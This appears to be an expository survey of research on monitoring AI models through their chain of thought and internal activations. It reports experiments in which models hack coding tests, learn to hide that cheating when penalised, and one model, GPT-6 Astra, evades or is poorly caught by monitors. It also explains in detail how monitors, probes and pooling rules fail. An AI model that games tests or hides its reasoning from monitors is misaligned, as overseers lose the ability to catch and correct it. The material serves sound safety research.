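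Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model behaviour π as p(R), where R is a goal and p is a planner, the process that turns goals into actions. Their subject is human behaviour, but the mathematics covers any agent. For every goal, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour. A person who wants R and plans well acts just like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second account, because it is about as simple as the first. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the agent that observation alone can't supply.

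The theorem assumes the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. An operator who knew this could predict the agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Not knowing the goal becomes a problem when the planner changes. Suppose an agent has never misused a login, either because it respects permissions or because it is bad at finding passwords. Both explanations fit all its past behaviour, but they lead to very different predictions once the operator upgrades the model.

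Rerunning the task with the Harlow statement in place can narrow the possibilities, but Smith and colleagues warn that changing the prompt may also lead a model to role-play. Chain-of-thought monitoring appeals to researchers partly because the text might directly reveal the model's goals and beliefs.

### Does a model have to write its reasoning down?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in the chain of thought. The stronger one, necessity, is that a transformer must use the text as working memory for any sufficiently long series of dependent steps. Transformers, which include nearly all leading language models, pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

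*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. If someone replaces a transformer's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below, however the developer trained the model.

One of their tests gives the model a list of rearrangements, drawn from a fixed set of 60, and asks which single rearrangement has the same effect as doing them all in order. Small transformers trained to write out each step solved lists of every length tested. When He and colleagues erased the steps, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60).

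On two sets of mathematics problems, open reasoning models lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy when their chains of thought were erased. This result is weaker support, because nobody knows the ceiling for those problems and erasing a chain also erases any answer already written in it. When He et al. kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

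Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask how much a model can do between readable points. Their measure counts the elementary operations, such as additions, that have to happen one after another. For the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, the count is at most 11,662 per token. That isn't 11,662 steps of reasoning, since a single layer uses up many operations, and the figure doesn't reveal which harmful plans would fit inside it. The measure is more useful for comparing designs:

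| Design | Upper bound on hidden serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Chain of thought kept as activations, not text | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound from L, T and D |

L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the activations and T_cot the number of hidden reasoning steps. In a standard transformer, a much longer text adds only a little hidden depth. If the reasoning stays in activations, every extra step adds another full pass through the model, and the necessity argument is no longer a reason to trust the monitor. The argument also weakens, though less sharply, as standard models get larger, because they do more computation for each token.

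The argument doesn't apply to easy tasks. The invoice agent needed almost no reasoning to try a login it had just found. Reconciling 41 invoices may have required a long chain of thought, but the agent could have decided to enter the archive at one point in that chain, using only its activations. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain can contain only innocent reasoning even on a hard task. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself elsewhere, would need planning that is hard to do without writing it out, but they leave open whether all of them would.

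A chain of thought that a model needs for a task also isn't necessarily readable. The proof by He and colleagues applies equally to a chain written in a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect readable text because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing and tend to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that this holds for now, but warn that much more training aimed only at correct answers could weaken the habit.

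The weaker reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that training encourages this by rewarding the final answer and leaving the chain as a private space where the model isn't penalised for what it writes. The habit can expose misbehaviour on easy tasks, and OpenAI found most leading models fairly monitorable, as covered under written reasoning. But models don't have to keep this habit, and it could weaken if their reasoning is limited in length or if they are aware that someone is reading it. A suspicious chain is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one on an easy task is poor evidence that the model is safe.

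Training pressure on the chain can undermine both arguments. A developer applies it directly by rewarding chains that look short, polite or safe. Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect pressure. Because the same weights produce the chain and the final answer, training the answer to look good can change the chain. Raters who see the chain may also unintentionally reward its appearance. Some direct training might still be worthwhile, since it could teach a model to reason more safely, but the developer would then have less reason to trust the chain as evidence.

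### Optimising against a monitor

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 training tasks and it cheats on 100. A monitor flags 90 of these runs and misses 10. The developer then penalises every flagged run until the flags stop. The model may have stopped cheating in the ways the monitor detects, which leaves 10 bad runs, or it may have switched to the kind of cheating the monitor misses, which leaves 100. The monitor flags no runs in either case. Its true-positive rate has fallen from 90% to zero, although nobody has changed the monitor.

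*A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) calls it obfuscation when pressure on the chain of thought hides unwanted reasoning from the monitor without preventing it. This can happen without the model intending it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a trained reflex, not a plan to fool the monitor.

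The general principle is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model of it:

M = G + ξ

M is the measured score, G is the true goal and ξ is the error in the measurement. For a monitor, M might be how safe a run looks and G how safe it is. Picking the runs with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for errors that raise the score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the harm is mild. If very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), G falls as M rises among the top scores.

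That model treats the error as independent of the goal, which is doubtful for a monitor that may fail more often on bad runs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when extreme values of both goal and error are rare, but it constructs a case with large errors where pushing the score too far does harm. Optimising against a monitor therefore doesn't always ruin it, but an operator rarely knows how large the monitor's worst errors are, and ordinary test runs may contain none of them.

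Combining several monitors helps only where their errors differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains that an error shared by every evaluator shifts the average score without causing disagreement, so optimisation can exploit it unnoticed. A developer can instead keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. Even that monitor loses some value if the developer changes the training each time it raises an alarm. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolutionary pressure, because the models that survive many training runs are those whose chains of thought didn't reveal misbehaviour.

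## Controlled experiments on monitoring written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually an ordinary language model prompted with instructions on what to look for. Many experiments test these monitors on coding tasks because a program can check whether an agent solved the problem or only got the tests to pass.

### What the monitor reads and answers

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) includes the full prompt of a monitor used at OpenAI. The monitor, GPT-4o, receives the coding task and then everything the agent wrote and did. It checks whether the agent, referred to as a student in the prompt, edited the tests, skipped them, got them to pass without doing the work, or hardcoded something in order to cheat. It writes a short report on these criteria, then answers A, which flags the run,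 if the agent tried to hack the tests, or B if it did not.

A monitor that gives one of two answers leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the monitor several times and taking a majority vote, and the vote count also serves as a rough score. With five answers per run, an operator who wants fewer false alarms can require four votes to flag the run, and one more worried about missed cases can act on two. Other monitors return a number directly. The operator then decides whether an alert joins a queue, pages an engineer or pauses the run.

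For the invoice agent, the monitor would receive the instructions, the list of permitted systems and the trajectory. It might have to determine whether the agent used a system outside the list and whether it did so knowingly. The log is enough to answer the first question, but the second is hard to answer without the chain of thought.

Researchers compare monitors that receive different parts of a run. An action-only monitor receives tool calls and outputs, a CoT-only monitor receives the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor receives both. Papers don't use these names consistently. Baker and colleagues' "CoT monitor" also received the actions when they used it on OpenAI's most advanced model, so those results don't show what the chain of thought can reveal by itself.

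### Watching a model learn to cheat

Baker and colleagues ran their monitor while OpenAI was training what was then its most capable reasoning model. In each task, the agent had to add a feature to some code so that all the tests passed. During training, it found two ways of cheating that worked on almost every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the testing software skip the tests.

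Both cheats leave recognisable text in the code, so the team could find them with a simple search and count how many the monitor had caught. When GPT-4o saw only actions and outputs, it caught 60% overall (40% of the early exits and 80% of the skipped tests). When it also saw the chain of thought, it caught 95% (93% of the early exits and 97% of the skipped tests). Precision was similar, at 77% with the chain of thought and 81% without, though these figures are rough because the team counted flags on any other kind of cheating as false alarms.

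The chain of thought made such a difference because the agent wrote out its plans so explicitly. In some runs it wrote "Let's hack" before doing so. In the two missed cases that Baker and colleagues show, the monitor identified the trick but judged it acceptable, once because the agent had also written some working code and once because the monitor treated the skipped tests as optional. With a stricter prompt, the monitor might have caught both.

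GPT-4o could monitor a model that was much better at programming than itself, which is encouraging because operators want cheap monitors. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did much worse and often failed to give a verdict. The 95% figure covers only two cheats, both of which the team already knew about. The researchers say they came across few other cheats that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't yet looked systematically.

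### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model with a penalty for every run the monitor flagged. In this experiment, the monitor read only the chain of thought. They let the model edit the tests but told it not to, and counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the originals.

Without a penalty, the agent cheated increasingly often during training, and it wrote about it so openly that the monitor eventually caught nearly every case. In a second training run, the agent was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This agent cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's true-positive rate fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) puts the result more strongly, saying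 that the penalty didn't stop most misbehaviour.

In OpenAI's examples, the unpenalised agent writes that it will skip all the tests and then does so. The penalised agent spends several paragraphs on why a counter might be increasing at the wrong moment, which looks like ordinary debugging, and then replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing. A monitor that could see the code change would have had a good chance of catching this. The experiment shows that the chain of thought can stop being useful as evidence, but it doesn't show that such an agent could evade a monitor with full context.

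Early in training, the penalty appeared to increase honest solutions without increasing cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the monitor didn't detect rose quickly. Baker and colleagues noticed this because they had a separate way to detect cheating.

They also tried using the monitor after training, by discarding flagged attempts and letting the agent try again up to 32 times. Midway through training, the unpenalised agent often couldn't produce any attempt that the monitor accepted. That is inconvenient, but the operator would at least know something was wrong.

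*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar test on other models, first on Qwen, an open model family, and then on Google's open model Gemma-4-12B with tasks in the proof language Lean 4. The table gives Gemma's averages for the first and last 20 batches of training, across three training runs for each type of reward.

| What the reward included | Monitor accuracy | Runs with cheating |
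|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 73% → 17% | 6% → 83% |
| Task score and monitor | 68% → 2% | 6% → 98% |
| Task score, monitor and mutual information | 65% → 51% | 5% → 18% |

A monitor that labeled every run honest would be right about 17% of the time at the end of the first row and 2% at the end of the second. The real monitor's accuracy was almost the same, so by then it was probably detecting very few of the dishonest runs.

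The first row is more surprising, because nothing in that reward depended on the monitor. In OpenAI's experiment, the unpenalised agent became easier to catch as it cheated more, whereas Gemma seems to have become harder to catch. The reason isn't clear, since the models, tasks and measures all differ, but leaving the chain of thought alone may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) supports this by identifying a faulty reward as a cause of lost monitorability in its own right.

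The third row shows a possible remedy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, a measure of how much the first reveals about the second. It needs no monitor and no examples labelled as bad. The method recovered useful evidence in models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, including some with compressed reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a strong model whose reasoning became uninformative on its own.

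### OpenAI's suite of 24 environments

Studying one kind of cheating in one kind of task provides little evidence about monitorability in general. In December 2025 OpenAI published a much broader study, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor tries to predict some property of what a model did, and the researchers compare its prediction with a trusted label. The evaluations follow three designs.

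In an **intervention** evaluation, researchers change one thing in the model's environment and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, they add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the model used it. A **process** evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can only be solved with one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an **outcome-property** evaluation, the monitor has to use the agent's reasoning or actions to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

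The main score is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. In the notation of the previous section, with t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate:

g-mean² = t × (1 − f)

The second factor is the true-negative rate, the share of harmless runs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags every run or none scores 0, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25. The invoice monitor described earlier, which caught 80% of bad runs and flagged 5% of harmless ones, would score 0.76.

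The score treats the two rates equally, which suits a comparison of models but can hide differences in precision, the share of flagged runs that are actually bad. Operators most need to know this share. A monitor with t = 90% and f = 5% and one with t = 85.6% and f = 0.1% both score 0.855, but if one run in 1,000 is bad, the first has a precision of about 2% and the second about 46%.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so intervention evaluations must guard against hints that appear to matter only by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's published evaluations to two other models, describes the procedure. For each question, the testers collect 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without. They use one set of answers to pick the questions where the intervention had an effect and a different set to calculate the score. Using the same answers for both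 would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

### What the 2025 study found

In almost every environment, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only actions and final outputs. OpenAI judged most of the leading reasoning models it tested fairly monitorable. It tested its own models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, and newer models have since replaced them all. Results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low in Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model changed its answer to please the user.

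Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were stronger or reasoned for longer before giving a verdict. This extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought, so an operator may get more from spending on monitoring if the chain is available. Asking the model follow-up questions, which is a way of getting explanations in words, also helped.

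OpenAI tested the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, by measuring monitorability at successive points in two of its largest training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't reduce monitorability much, but noted that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

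Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This fits the theory that a larger model can do more in its activations before it has to write anything down.

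An operator can use this by choosing the smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computing or slightly weaker results a **monitorability tax**. The invoice company might accept it, since nobody minds if the reconciliation takes ten minutes longer. A company answering customers in real time might not, and OpenAI left the extra waiting time out of its comparison.

OpenAI acknowledges some weaknesses in the size experiment. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. It also measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding. In the wider suite, models may recognise that they are being tested. As models behave better, they also produce fewer bad runs to measure a monitor on. Neutral tasks, like identifying a theorem, would still work, but nobody knows how well a monitor's performance on them predicts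 its performance on real misbehaviour.

### Does the reasoning name the cause of an answer?

Hint tests, used since at least 2023, address the older question of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Baker and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict a standard, because only the complete set of activations could represent everything the model computed. They ask instead whether the written reasoning contains the information needed to predict one property of the model's behaviour.

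Under this narrower definition, a monitor can fail because the information is missing from the chain or because it is there in a form the monitor can't read. If a second monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there and the first monitor failed to read it. If every monitor fails, the cause is uncertain.

It is also hard to know which answers a hint caused. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70 of 100 attempts with a hint and 40 of 100 without. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 70 correct answers, or 43%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that takes the share of correct, hinted attempts where the monitor reports the hint's influence and divides it by this minimum:

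score = min(share reported / minimum share caused, 1)

A monitor that reports the hint in 30 of the 70 attempts gets the full score of 1, even if those aren't the 30 in which the hint caused the outcome. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that an outcome counts as caused by the hint only if it wouldn't have happened without it, and that researchers generally can't identify which outcomes those are. They can run the question again without the hint, but they can't replay the same attempt. A monitor that reported the hint in all 70 attempts would also score 1, which is one reason to prefer a measure like g-mean² that counts false alarms.

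Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), at Harvard, report independent quantitative results in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small open models from 2025 with reinforcement learning and tested them during training, mostly with hints in mathematics, coding, science and general questions, using another open model as the monitor. The best average g-mean² was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A monitor that was correct on 80% of hinted cases and 80% of unhinted cases would score 0.64, so even the better result allows many mistakes. Scores from models this small are weak evidence of how monitorable current systems are, but the changes during training are informative.

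As in OpenAI's study, most of the improvement came early. In the first 300 training steps, the best scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training material. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. Training on science questions alone made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science and much less so on code. The best results came from including tasks that require a model to follow detailed instructions.

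Xiong and colleagues also found that getting better at tasks didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor. They attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and they didn't find that answers depended more on the written reasoning. A rising score may therefore mean that the model mentions hints more often, even though its answers depend no more on the reasoning than before. Scores were lower on harder test questions, which seems to conflict with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down more of its reasoning. On those questions, the model may have needed the written reasoning to reach its answer but still left out the hint.

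### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and warned in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in adversarial tests.

The decline also appeared in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the 2025 suite and a few newer environments, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. CoT-only and full-context monitoring were both worse for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Action-only monitoring was better for Astra.

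Most of the decline in CoT-only monitoring came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, the gap largely closed in several environments, including one where the coding tasks can't be solved honestly. An operator can therefore recover some monitorability by having Astra reason for longer, though full-context monitoring stayed worse even for the longest chains.

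In two environments, length didn't explain the gap. One tests for destructive actions. The other concerns health questions and a patient's opinion. There, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared to be independent of that information, so a monitor would find a sensible argument and no sign of the influence. Astra also tended to describe cheating on the impossible coding tasks as routine restructuring, while Sol more openly wrote that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

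Astra's better action-only scores only partly reflect a real gain. In two environments, its final answers acknowledged the intervention more often. But in a third, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI stresses that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This difference is hard to interpret because monitorability has also fallen. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's bad runs and 40% of another's, the second model would receive half as many flags for the same behaviour. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* similarly objects that OpenAI bases part of its case for Astra's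 good behaviour on the chain of thought while reporting that the chain of thought has become less reliable. Tests that check the model's actions directly are less affected by this problem.

### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons. In 2025, OpenAI tracked individual models through reinforcement learning to see whether their monitorability changed. In 2026, it compared two finished models that differ in much more than reinforcement learning. Astra's lower score therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop, and the stable scores in 2025 weren't evidence that the next generation would be as easy to monitor.

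Astra's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture weren't responsible for the increase. It found that this control rose together with Astra's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

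The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without a chain of thought, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute cautioned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It didn't test whether Astra could actually evade monitors.

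*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to greater ability but argues that ability can't explain all of it, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest and is concentrated in tests where honest reasoning would count against the model. The commentary suggests that recurrent depth may also contribute. In this design, a model passes its activations through some layers more than once before writing the next token, so it can do more computation between readable tokens. OpenAI considers the effect minimal in Astra.

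The concentration in sensitive tests is suggestive, but the commentary acknowledges that greater ability could also explain it. An easy task can lead to an empty reasoning chain whether or not the model is concealing its reasoning. Separating the explanations would require training otherwise similar models with and without the suspected change, which only the developer could realistically do for a model of Astra's size.

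Developers could reverse the drop in monitorability if a design choice or a flaw in training caused it. But if monitorability falls whenever models become more capable, operators should expect the chain of thought to become less useful with each upgrade, and should repeat their monitor tests whenever they change models.

### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI isn't alone in reporting a decline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had published up to October 2026. Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. These reports make it less likely that Astra is an isolated case, but each developer used its own, mostly private tests, so nobody can say whose model is easiest to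 monitor.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five things: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the model's basic design, how readable the chain is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much reading the chain adds to reading actions alone. At least one of the three developers had published something on each of the five, but none had covered them all.

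Outsiders can run OpenAI's published evaluations on models that expose their full reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* did this for Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and found them equally monitorable on the process tasks. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's results for its own models this way, because those models' raw chains of thought aren't public.

These scores are for monitors that read the raw chain of thought, so an operator who gets only summaries may have even less information. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

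## Controlled experiments on monitoring internal activations

A text monitor has little to read when a model writes an empty chain of thought or the operator receives no summary. The model still computes activations for every token, so a probe can score the run. Only the developer, or an operator who runs an open model on its own hardware, can use such a probe.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a model's activations into a single score. Suppose the invoice operator runs an open model and wants a probe for "using a login without permission". The operator first collects perhaps 500 runs in which the agent had permission to use a login and 500 in which it didn't. It then feeds each run through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token's activations are a list of numbers, a. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192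 numbers.

The probe has a weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts the token's score, z, to a value between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, a program adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the bad examples and close to 0 on the harmless ones. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label, so it is largest for confident mistakes.

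A run has many tokens, so the operator also needs a pooling rule to combine their scores into one. Finally, the operator chooses a threshold for the pooled score, preferably using examples left out of the fitting.

For simplicity, suppose each token had only three activations, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A token with activations (2, 0.5, 1) gets a score of z = 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3, so p = 0.95. If the other three tokens in the text score −0.9, −1 and 0.2, the mean of the four scores is 0.325, which gives p = 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, a probe that takes the maximum score flags this text, but one that averages the scores does not.

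The choice of rule matters more in long texts. The last column of the table shows the result when 96 harmless tokens, each scoring −1, follow the first four.

| Pooling rule | p, 4 tokens | p, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Softmax (weights each score by e^z) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

As a text gets longer, the mean loses the signal among the harmless tokens, and the softmax does too, but more slowly. The maximum keeps the signal, but a single stray score can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, a text of 900,000 harmless tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

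### Why a probe costs little

A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, whereas a language model used as a monitor has to process the whole run with its own network. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. A linear probe that read all 80 layers would still need about 12,000 times fewer operations than that monitor.

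A probe can also produce scores while the model is generating text. The invoice operator could have a score while the agent was still writing the login request, early enough to hold the request back.

The estimate assumes that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute, which is reasonable when the probe runs alongside the model. It is less reasonable when activations are saved for later, since Yu and colleagues found that heavy capture can slow a model several times over. Without saved activations, an operator who wants to try a new probe on last month's runs has to feed them all through the model again. The estimate also leaves out labelling and training.

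### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the context suggests that a model's output or actions could have serious consequences. A typical case is a user asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice.

They had GPT-4o write the training examples. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. For testing, they used six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, statements about mental health and conversations involving tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and they dropped the cases it marked as ambiguous.

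The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison monitors were Llama and Gemma models, some only prompted and others further trained on the same synthetic examples. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across the six datasets, about the same as the medium-sized monitors (8 to 12 billion parameters) but lower than the large prompted models.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to block users' requests by itself. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

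In their own cascade, they sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its score with the probe's. When the language model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, sending it 40% of cases worked as well as using it alone on all of them. This routing rule suits their test sets, in which half the cases were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, few cases are high-stakes, so one with a median score is probably harmless, and an operator would do better to send the cases with the highest scores.

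The probe's AUROC of 0.91 partly measures its agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases. Human reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it still relied on single words. For example, it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted model. An operator with a small budget may gain more from labelling a few dozen of its own runs than from trying another probe design.

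### Long and multi-turn inputs at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to make probes reliable enough for a public service. The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to classify whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The researchers trained them mostly on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly ordinary code.

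A linear probe that took the mean missed 99.1% of the harmful long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9%. The softmax row in the earlier example shows a mild version of the same problem.

One of their new designs, MultiMax, has several sets of weights, called heads. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up those scores:

z = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

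Here vₕ is the set of weights for head h, and yⱼ is a small network's output for the activations at token j. Harmless tokens can't lower the score, however long the prompt is, but they can raise it. A version with 20 heads missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the ordinary ones.

The design they selected slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage can still stand out.

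| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe (sliding window) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
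| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The weighted error in the last column combines nine kinds of mistake. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request, because nearly all real users are harmless.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The sliding window gets most of the benefit without the added cost.

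It helped much less with multi-turn conversations, in which the harmful purpose becomes clear only after several messages. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of them. A ten-token window can detect that purpose only if the model's activations carry it forward from earlier messages. The training data may also be part of the reason, since only 41 of its 3,175 examples were harmful multi-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but raised more false alarms on harmless conversations about security.

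In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't support their statement, made at one point in the paper, that the variant outperforms every language model they tested. The error bars are wide, so "comparable" is a fairer description, which is still impressive for a probe that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

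A cascade that combined the probe with Flash had a lower error than either monitor alone while sending Flash about 8% of cases. The probe clears cases that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer cases to Flash, since sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if prompts were the same length. Again, many of the error bars overlap.

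Google has since added probes for cyberattack requests to the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say these findings directly informed that work. They call the deployment successful but give no error rates from it. The experiments also covered only user inputs. The same designs have not been tested for flagging a model's own output partway through a run, which matters more for agents.

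### Anthropic's fall from 23% to about 1%

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, explain why a few percent of monitoring overhead matters to an operator. A bank that uses agents to sign up thousands of customers a day incurs that overhead on every step of every case, and they argue that most companies haven't yet built anything to limit it.

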